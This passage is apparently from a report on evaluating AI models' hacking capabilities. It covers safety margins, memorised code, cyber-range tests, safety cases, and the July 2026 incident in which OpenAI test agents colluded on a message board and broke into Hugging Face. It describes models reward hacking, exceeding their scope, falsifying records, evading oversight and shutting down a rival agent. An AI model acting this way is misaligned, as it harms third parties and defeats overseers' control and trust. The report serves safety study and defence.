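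Records of failed attempts also help show whether a score is a ceiling. METR (2024) advises evaluators to separate failures that are easy to fix from real limits on what a model can do. A model that can't exploit a flaw after many well-organised attempts may have reached a real limit. One that formats its commands badly or keeps waiting for a frozen program probably hasn't, because an attacker could fix that quickly. Much of gpt-oss's trouble came from such fixable errors, so its low hacking score is a weaker guide to what a patient attacker could do with it.

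METR's *autonomy evals guide* suggests correcting such failures during the test to see what the model does next. This takes a lot of work, though METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete its whole procedure within a month. Evaluators who lack the time can at least report how many failures came from tools and give a second score that excludes them.

METR recommends using the best-performing version of a model, or explaining why the chosen version should perform best. A report that describes one checkpoint in one scaffold, with no sign that the evaluators tried others, leaves out much of what an attacker would do.

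It also matters whether anyone outside the team tried to beat the score, as AISI did in Che and colleagues' study. Outsiders bring methods the evaluators haven't thought of, and they have less reason to stop at a convenient result. An outside reviewer who only reads the plan can suggest improvements but can't show that the score is hard to beat. Showing that requires a skilled person who has the weights and enough computing power and time to try.

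### Safety margins

Since no test finds everything, an evaluator can add a safety margin. If S is the best score found, M is the margin and T is the score that calls for stronger safeguards, the developer acts when:

S + M ≥ T

Che and colleagues compare this kind of caution to structural engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load. Engineers can choose a sensible multiple because they have measured real loads and broken many samples of the same materials. Evaluators have far less evidence for choosing one. METR has outlined research that could help set a margin for later improvements in training and tools, but there is no accepted number.

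Past gains are an obvious basis for choosing the margin, but they vary widely. OpenAI added less than four points to gpt-oss's hacking score, *Cyber-Zero* added 11.4 points to a Qwen model's, and *CyberFactory* added 28.5 points to a newer Qwen model's on a different test. Suppose a developer had set T at 50% on that last test and chosen a margin of 12 points, just enough to cover the gain in *Cyber-Zero*. The newer Qwen model originally scored 29.6%. Adding the margin gives 41.6%, which is below T, so the developer would have taken no action. After training, the model scored 58.1%.

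An evaluator who has already trained the model seriously can use a smaller margin, because it only has to cover what a better attacker would add. But a fixed number of points is still a poor margin for long attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 necessary steps, and the model completes each one 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.9³², or about 3%. If better training raises the rate per step to 97%, the chance of finishing rises to about 38%. An improvement of seven points per step therefore raises the score by about 35 points, far more than a ten-point margin would cover.

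Evaluators can instead build the margin into the test. They can give the model several times the attacker's computing power, add experts who help when it gets stuck, or reveal the first few steps of an attack. If the model still fails with these advantages, it is probably some way from succeeding without them. This gives evaluators a measurement instead of a guess about how many points to add, although extra resources can't substitute for a training method that nobody has invented.

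The margin also has to last until someone can act on a new result. That takes about three months if the developer keeps the weights private and tests every quarter, but it could take years if the weights are published.

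## What the score says about real attacks and about models acting on their own

A safety margin allows for attackers who train models better than the evaluators did, but it doesn't correct for a test that is a poor guide to real attacks. A model can score well because it has memorized the answers, or because nobody is defending the target. Even a score that reflects real attacking ability doesn't show whether the model would ever attack something its operators hadn't asked it to.

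### Remembered code

To test whether a model can find flaws, evaluators often plant one in a well-known open-source program. The program is realistic, and the evaluators know where the flaw is. But the model was probably trained on the original program. If it has memorized the original, it can look for lines that have changed, which is much easier than working out what is wrong with the code.

In October 2026, Irregular examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In some of these runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop the model from using remembered code, because the code is stored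 in its weights.

The 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five successes were false. If a model succeeds in a share s of its runs, and memory contributed to a share m of the successes, then its success rate without memory lies somewhere between:

s × (1 − m) and s

With m at 80%, a measured success rate of 50% could correspond to anything from 10% to 50%. To narrow that range, an evaluator needs code the model can't have seen. A Security's specially built web applications are better for this. OpenAI's set of recent Chrome flaws partly helps, since a model can't have read about those flaws but has probably read a lot of the surrounding code.

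Memory can also help a real attacker somewhat. A lot of commercial software contains open-source code, and a model that has memorized the original might detect flaws a company introduced when changing it. Memory is much less useful for finding a flaw that was already in the original, because the remembered version has the same flaw. Zero-day exploits, which are central to OpenAI's Critical level, often depend on such flaws.

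Fine-tuning can make the problem worse, because an evaluator who gathers training examples from public competitions and code repositories may include code that appears in the test. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a leading score on CyberGym, which uses known flaws, after the model's extra training. The gains may be entirely real, but an evaluator can't tell from the score how much of them would carry over to unfamiliar code. One way to check is to measure how much training raises scores on both the usual test and a set of new, private tasks. If it adds 25 points on the usual test and 7 on the private tasks, 7 is the safer estimate of the new skill, unless the private tasks are much harder.

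In other tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by getting around a rule that the task depends on. Other models cheat too. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A program that checks only the answer will count these runs as successes, and if trainers use the same program for reinforcement learning, they may teach the model to break rules. So evaluators need to read a sample of the successful runs as well as the failures.

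The more convincing evidence of GLM-5.3's ability comes from Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, which draw on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. It had to coordinate several machines and repair its own scripts when they failed, and remembering a source file would be little help with either.

Tests on real products are another way to avoid the problem, because nobody has published the answers. Irregular reports that in its FrontierCyber tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

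### Zero Energy

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and evaluators use cyber ranges to test the rest. AISI began by adapting public CTF challenges, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI then started building its own ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

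Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range keeps the corporate, management and research systems separate, gives administrators a dedicated workstation, and uses software to monitor each machine for malicious activity. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

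On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure fault cut short one other run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

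Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no planted attack route. The models had to form hypotheses about how the defended services worked, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier ranges. They are therefore much less likely to have relied on remembered answers, although they no doubt knew a lot about the standard software involved.

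The conditions of the test differed from those of a real attack in several ways, and they don't all push the result in the same direction:

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Fair for a thief with the weights, too generous for an ordinary customer |
| No security team watched or responded | Makes the attack easier |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Makes the attack easier |
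| AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and used patches from before September 2026 | Makes the attack easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear, since it lacks both some modern defences and many common weaknesses |
| The models had no internet access and no human help | Makes the attack harder |

AISI had intended the models to compromise an outward-facing machine first, but the router error let them skip that step. The result is so far evidence only of what the models can do once an attacker is partly inside the network. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

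Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least about 78% (0.05^(1/12)), but only on this network and under these conditions.

A real attack also has other stages. Suppose an attacker gets a foothold in 10% of the companies they try, the model takes over 90% of those networks, and defenders fail to stop half of the takeovers. The chance of success against any one company is:

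0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 4.5%

If the attacker tries 1,000 companies, there would still be 45 victims, and the 100 runs that follow a foothold would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. These rates are invented, but they show how a model with a near-perfect score on a range could succeed against only a small share of real targets and still do a great deal of damage. Estimating real risk also requires data on detection and initial access, neither of which Zero Energy measured.

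Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

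Haigh expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. If he is right, the test condition with safeguards switched off will soon seem the most realistic one.

AISI describes the result as a minimum, since better tools, more computing power or human guidance could improve it. In one generation, OpenAI's models went from completing no runs on this range to completing all of them, so a developer who tracked only completed runs would have had no warning.

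### The argument from inability

The conditions that made Zero Energy easier make Sol's failure stronger evidence and the two Astra models' success weaker evidence. Sol never took over the research systems, even though it had no safeguards holding it back, no defenders to avoid and more access than AISI intended. It probably couldn't have broken into a better-defended version of the same network either, at least without further training or better tools. Similarly, a model that fails even when it remembers some of the code probably lacks the skill.

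This is why evaluators have also used hacking tests to argue that a model is unlikely to cause a loss of control, which means a model acting against its operators, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. Such harm requires the model to be able to do it, to attempt it and to get past whatever stands in its way:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(attempts, if able) × P(gets past safeguards, if it attempts)

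If an evaluator can show that P(able) is at most 1%, then P(harm) is at most 1%, even if the model would always try and no safeguard would work. If P(able) is 99%, this reasoning shows only that P(harm) is at most 99%, and the high score provides no information about whether the model would try. Once the evaluator has ruled out sandbagging, a very low score under the strongest elicitation can therefore support a claim of low risk without any knowledge of the model's inclinations.

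*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sums up the idea as a claim that a system isn't capable of serious harm "even if it attempts to". Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked it out in detail for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. The template has four main steps:

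1. State the overall claim that releasing the model creates no unacceptable hacking risk.
2. Describe the easiest ways in which it could cause serious harm, giving an attacker, a method and a target for each. One example is a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. Choose test tasks, such as CTF challenges, that indicate whether the model could help with each attack, and explain why they are good indicators.
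4. Run the tests in several ways, for example with the model alone and with people using it, and show that the attacker doesn't reach the level of the next, more skilled type of attacker.

Goemans and colleagues also ask developers to write down "defeaters", which are specific reasons why the argument might fail. The choice of tasks is an obvious place to look, because a model might fail every CTF challenge in the set and still be good at something the set doesn't include.

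Starting with the easiest attacks saves a lot of work, because a model that can't manage a basic attack presumably can't manage an advanced one. But this assumes that models find tasks hard in the same order as people do, which is not always a safe assumption. Sol did no worse on FrontierCyber's Hard challenges than on its Easy ones. An evaluator should therefore include at least a few hard tasks even if the model fails the easy ones.

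Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for new kinds of attack the template has the developer monitor the model's use after release. If something unexpected appears, the developer responds and revises the safety case. This works much less well for models with open weights, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that the safety case for such a model may need more foresight.

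The template considers only human attackers and leaves loss of control to a separate safety case. To apply the same reasoning to loss of control, an evaluator has to treat the model as the attacker and the developer's own systems as the target. The model would start with inside access that few criminals have, so a low score on attacks from outside would not be enough, and the test would have to start with the access the model has in normal use.

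### Once models pass the tests

When Goemans and colleagues wrote the template in 2024, developers largely relied on the argument that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, often without setting it out. Models have since passed one test after another. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always completed the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI uses this set to estimate the longest task a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. It capped how much text each model could process per task, and said that without the cap it could no longer calculate a reliable estimate.

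When a model passes a test, the developer loses its reason for saying that the model can't cause the harm in question. The pass doesn't prove that the model can, because the developer may have chosen an easy test on purpose. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it responded by expanding its tests of safeguards and security controls.

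That response is a different kind of argument. Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from control and trustworthiness arguments. Control means that existing safeguards prevent the harm, and trustworthiness means that the model could cause the harm but reliably doesn't. A developer that keeps the weights can use either of these when it can't argue inability. Neither helps much against misuse of an open-weight model, so its developer has to argue that the marginal risk is small.

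It is also hard to say exactly when a model has passed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists the thresholds that the Forum's members use. One of Meta's is automated compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best practices such as full patching. Zero Energy comes close to this, but it was small and not fully up to date. The Forum considers it an open question how test performance translates into actual risk.

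When tests stop being informative, developers may rely on opinion instead. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Evaluators of hacking ability will face the same temptation as their own tests saturate.

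### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in February. Misaligned models are those whose aims conflict with what people intend. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of how models behaved in controlled tests. In one test, Mythos 5 shut down another AI agent that was competing with it.

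Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

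The limits they relied on can't have been just a lack of hacking skill, because Mythos 5 could already consistently take over one of AISI's simulated company networks. A catastrophic loss of control would probably require much more than hacking skill, including the ability to pursue a harmful aim for a long time without anyone noticing. Anthropic's own argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities like this. A hacking score measures only some of the relevant abilities, so a developer can't use a low score to rule out the others.

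Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. It included examples missing from the public version, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

If a model is considered safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, the same conclusion may not apply to the next model. In its November follow-up, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

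### Whether benchmarks predicted a real intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the models' ability to do this, at least, was no surprise. The intrusion required at least three previously unknown flaws. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had found several such flaws in real products during Irregular's tests and could consistently take over one of AISI's simulated company networks. Epoch's index of hacking ability, which combines several tests, also showed Sol and Mythos far above the earlier trend.

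Outside the tests, the models used the same skills they had shown in them, including chaining several exploits together. This is good evidence that the tests measure real ability, and it counters the common complaint that high scores come only from artificial puzzles.

The main objection is that the scores could not have predicted that a model would attack Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the models to do so, and Epoch accepts that the fact they did it anyway is a separate and very important matter. The scores would have been just as consistent with a summer without an attack. Picking out the relevant benchmarks after the event also involves some hindsight, although Epoch says the exact details would have been hard to predict.

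A better warning came from a smaller incident that Epoch also mentions. AISI had accidentally given a model an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into the evaluation system, which set off a security alert. This was evidence of what a model might do when it couldn't succeed by permitted means, whereas a high score would only have helped AISI estimate how much damage to expect if the model tried.

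OpenAI later built a test of this behaviour that gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its assigned limits. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48.2% of cases, while the more capable Astra never did. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily more inclined to break rules. OpenAI also reports that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

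But AISI found the opposite in its simulations, where Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will later install. A model's inclination to take unauthorised actions evidently depends a lot on the situation, so good behaviour in one test is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

A model may also cause harm without meaning to attack anything real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A hacking score can't show whether a model that attacks a real company thinks the company is simulated or knows it is real and carries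 on.

The trained checkpoint from an upper-bound evaluation is a particularly poor guide to inclination, because the evaluators have removed its refusals and rewarded it for breaking into systems. Its score is relevant to the released model, because someone could train that model in the same way. But whether the checkpoint attacks a system outside the test or stays within its limits doesn't show what the released model would do. Tests of inclination therefore need to use the model that people will run, with the tools and permissions it will have.

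## Preventing harm while the tests run

To find out how much damage a model could do, evaluators switch off its safeguards, give it hard targets and let it work for a long time. They rely on the test environment to keep the model's attacks away from real systems. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's test environments failed to contain the models inside it, and they broke into Hugging Face.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

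OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of copies, or agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The isolation failed, and from 8 July agents could reach the internet and one another.

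Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of Sol.

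OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Once they controlled part of one server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

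OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own network, where the agents read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July OpenAI connected the two attacks and disclosed its involvement the next day.

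Wijk and colleagues found that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated grader. OpenAI had at first said that they wanted the test's solutions. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the grader would read their records and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so they could have passed with the flags they already had. Securing the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

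OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and those of other states have asked it to preserve documents. It is less clear what regulators elsewhere can demand. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model, which did most of the hacking.

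### Evaluation or training

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests for the test and run them without the filters it uses in its products. Sol was not a helpful-only model, and Wijk and colleagues understood that the research model wasn't one either. There is no public account of OpenAI fine-tuning either model on exploit data for the test.

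The break-in is therefore evidence about maximum-capability testing in general, not an example of malicious fine-tuning going wrong. Malicious fine-tuning is a more demanding form of this testing, and a model that has also had weeks of training in hacking would probably be harder to contain.

Some commentators object to calling the incident an evaluation accident. OODA Loop's *What Happened* argues that OpenAI's models built their message board during training, "without the excuse of" a hacking test. OpenAI's own chronology partly supports this claim. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed for its task, so it left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer. OpenAI wiped that board in early July without understanding its importance, and agents running ExploitGym built another, which they used against Hugging Face. The habit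 of leaving notes seems to have come from training, but the break-in happened during an evaluation.

During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received full reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings this way more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model for hacking could reinforce the same habit without noticing, so isolation and monitoring need to be in place before training starts.

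### Impossible tasks and no way to give up

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the flaw that the task specifies. According to the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail. An agent assigned one of those targets had no acceptable way to succeed or to give up. The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board.

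Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some of those had concluded that they had no way to report anything.

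This creates a conflict for upper-bound evaluations, because long time limits and persistence also raise scores. As a compromise, the evaluator can let the model declare a task impossible, then count the attempt as a failure and start again with a fresh copy. The evaluator can still calculate pass@k, and no single agent spends days on a hopeless task. Dropping the unsolved tasks would be safer still, but a stronger model might show its new ability on those tasks. Evaluators could instead run them separately, in small batches that someone watches.

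### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents running ExploitGym. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity took an internal service offline, and investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet early the next day.

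Part of the problem was that, according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that agents had been communicating, although other employees had already seen them do so.

OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and flags signs of cheating or hacking. OpenAI had applied it to many training runs and to most of its internal coding agents, but wasn't using it on these tests. The company now says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

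OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after the incident, and for its investigation it had improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour that occurred. Success on this incident is therefore weak evidence that the system would catch a different one. An earlier alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received the June alert let the run continue.

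Measuring a model's full ability does not require leaving monitoring off, because a monitor that only reads activity and raises an alarm does not affect the score. Filters that block hacking requests, however, would ruin the test, as Wang and colleagues found.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also isolates high-risk tests more strictly, with more than one independent barrier around each, and uses its own models to look for weaknesses in those barriers. In training, it is increasingly using graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

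### What outsiders could check

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could test only part of it, because the company limited their work to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether the planned fixes were adequate.

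OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it let them quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that as they wrote, they considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again. Some critics thought the terms far too restrictive and called for the kind of access that air-crash investigators have.

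More access changed the findings. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The transcripts they had on the first two visits covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third visit, they had a fuller set and discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. They still had to leave most of the reading to Sol, one of the two models involved, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

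Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not released the exact prompt it gave the agents. Other evaluators therefore can't tell how clearly the prompt forbade attacks on outside systems, or whether better wording would have helped.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking test runs. It found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to figures quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). The six runs affected three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before Anthropic noticed it.

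Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing partner running the exercises, left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out. Anthropic had deliberately switched off their hacking safeguards. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

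AISI reported another case on 4 August. Mythos 5, again without its hacking safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Sabin reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, but much less is known about that case.

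No single fix would have prevented all of these incidents, because their causes differed. Stronger barriers might have stopped OpenAI's agents, and a check of the connection could have caught the mistake in Anthropic's tests. Neither would have helped AISI, whose model used access it was supposed to have. Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

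### Testing whether a model stays within its limits

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task while it works on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower when the model had the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. An evaluator could keep similar instructions in a maximum-capability test, after checking on a small sample that the instructions don't lower the score.

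Among OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6 Astra never went out of bounds in tests of this kind, and GPT-6 Cyber did so 0.07% of the time.

Even that rate isn't low enough to replace isolation. If each run has a 0.07% chance of going out of bounds, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is:

1 − 0.9993ⁿ

For 1,000 runs this is about 50%, and for 10,000 it is 99.9%. In July the runs were not independent either. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were already on the message board before the attack, and more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Hundreds of agents can use one agent's discovery to attack, so the number of copies running at once matters as much as how well each one behaves.

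### Questions to ask before a test

A reviewer who has to approve a test like this should get specific answers, with names attached, to at least these questions:

1. Who can stop the test, and will they be awake? Much of the attack on Hugging Face took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July. Somebody on duty needs the authority to stop every run without asking permission, and should practise doing it beforehand. If nobody answers an alarm, the test should stop automatically, which OpenAI is working towards.
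2. Who can restart it? After an incident, that person should know what the agents were doing and why, as well as which weakness they used. OpenAI restarted its tests after fixing the weakness.
3. Which third parties could the model hurt? Companies that host the test's data are obvious candidates, since a model looking for answers will probably go there. OpenAI's agents also used other people's accounts on four further services. The evaluator should have a security contact at each likely target and a plan for warning them within hours. Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker that OpenAI could have identified.
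4. Who has checked the isolation, and did they try to break it? The developer and any outside testing company should each confirm what the model can reach. Someone other than the team running the test should then attack the environment with a model at least as capable as the one under test.
5. Which safeguards are off, and why? The evaluator should justify each one separately and keep any that don't affect the score.
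6. How many agents will run, and for how long? A first batch of 50, with someone reading the transcripts before the next batch starts, would reveal many problems while they are still small.
7. What can an agent do when it is stuck? It needs a way to report a broken task or alert a person, and the evaluators should try this out on a task that they know is impossible.

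## Storing the trained model and deciding what to publish

After the tests, the developer still has the fine-tuned model, which is better at hacking than the one it plans to release, and detailed records of its training. Either can leak months later, when the people who oversaw the tests have moved on to other work.

### What a thief would gain

The trained checkpoint is most valuable to a thief who couldn't have made it. Removing a model's refusals costs little, as Anthropic showed with GLM-5.3, but training a model to hack well costs more and requires working practice targets and people who know how to run the training.

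If the original weights are public, someone who steals the trained copy saves only the effort of training it. OpenAI's hacking copy of gpt-oss would have been of little use to a thief, because the training had barely improved it. The Qwen model in *CyberFactory* would have been more useful, since its score on one test almost doubled. If the original is closed, the thief also gets a base model that nobody can download, so a trained copy of a closed model needs the strongest protection. The copy becomes less useful to a thief as open-weight models catch up, although one with effective extra training would stay ahead for longer.

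RAND (2024) points out that the weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. Fine-tuning can weaken this protection, because some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the adjustments in a separate, much smaller file. If the original model is open-weight, a thief can download it and needs to steal only that file.

### Who can reach it

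RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
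| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) doesn't cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. This matters a lot for a trained checkpoint, because researchers, engineers, contractors and outside testers may all work with it. RAND lets each organisation choose its own level, but SL3 seems a sensible minimum for such a checkpoint. SL3 would not be enough for a trained copy of a closed model already at OpenAI's Critical level, because it would interest foreign intelligence services.

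RAND's list of routes includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. Upper-bound evaluations create many such copies, since careful evaluators save several checkpoints during training to find the best one. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still store weights on their own hardware and laptops. This would not meet even SL2, which requires developers to keep weights only on servers and to track copies across the network.

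Developers need to have secure storage ready before training starts, because they can't fix it in the middle of a test. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls and estimates that an organisation would need six to 12 months to put them in place. OpenAI has set a precedent for waiting. When it decided in August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it paused any work with the model that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*.

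### A leak through a contractor

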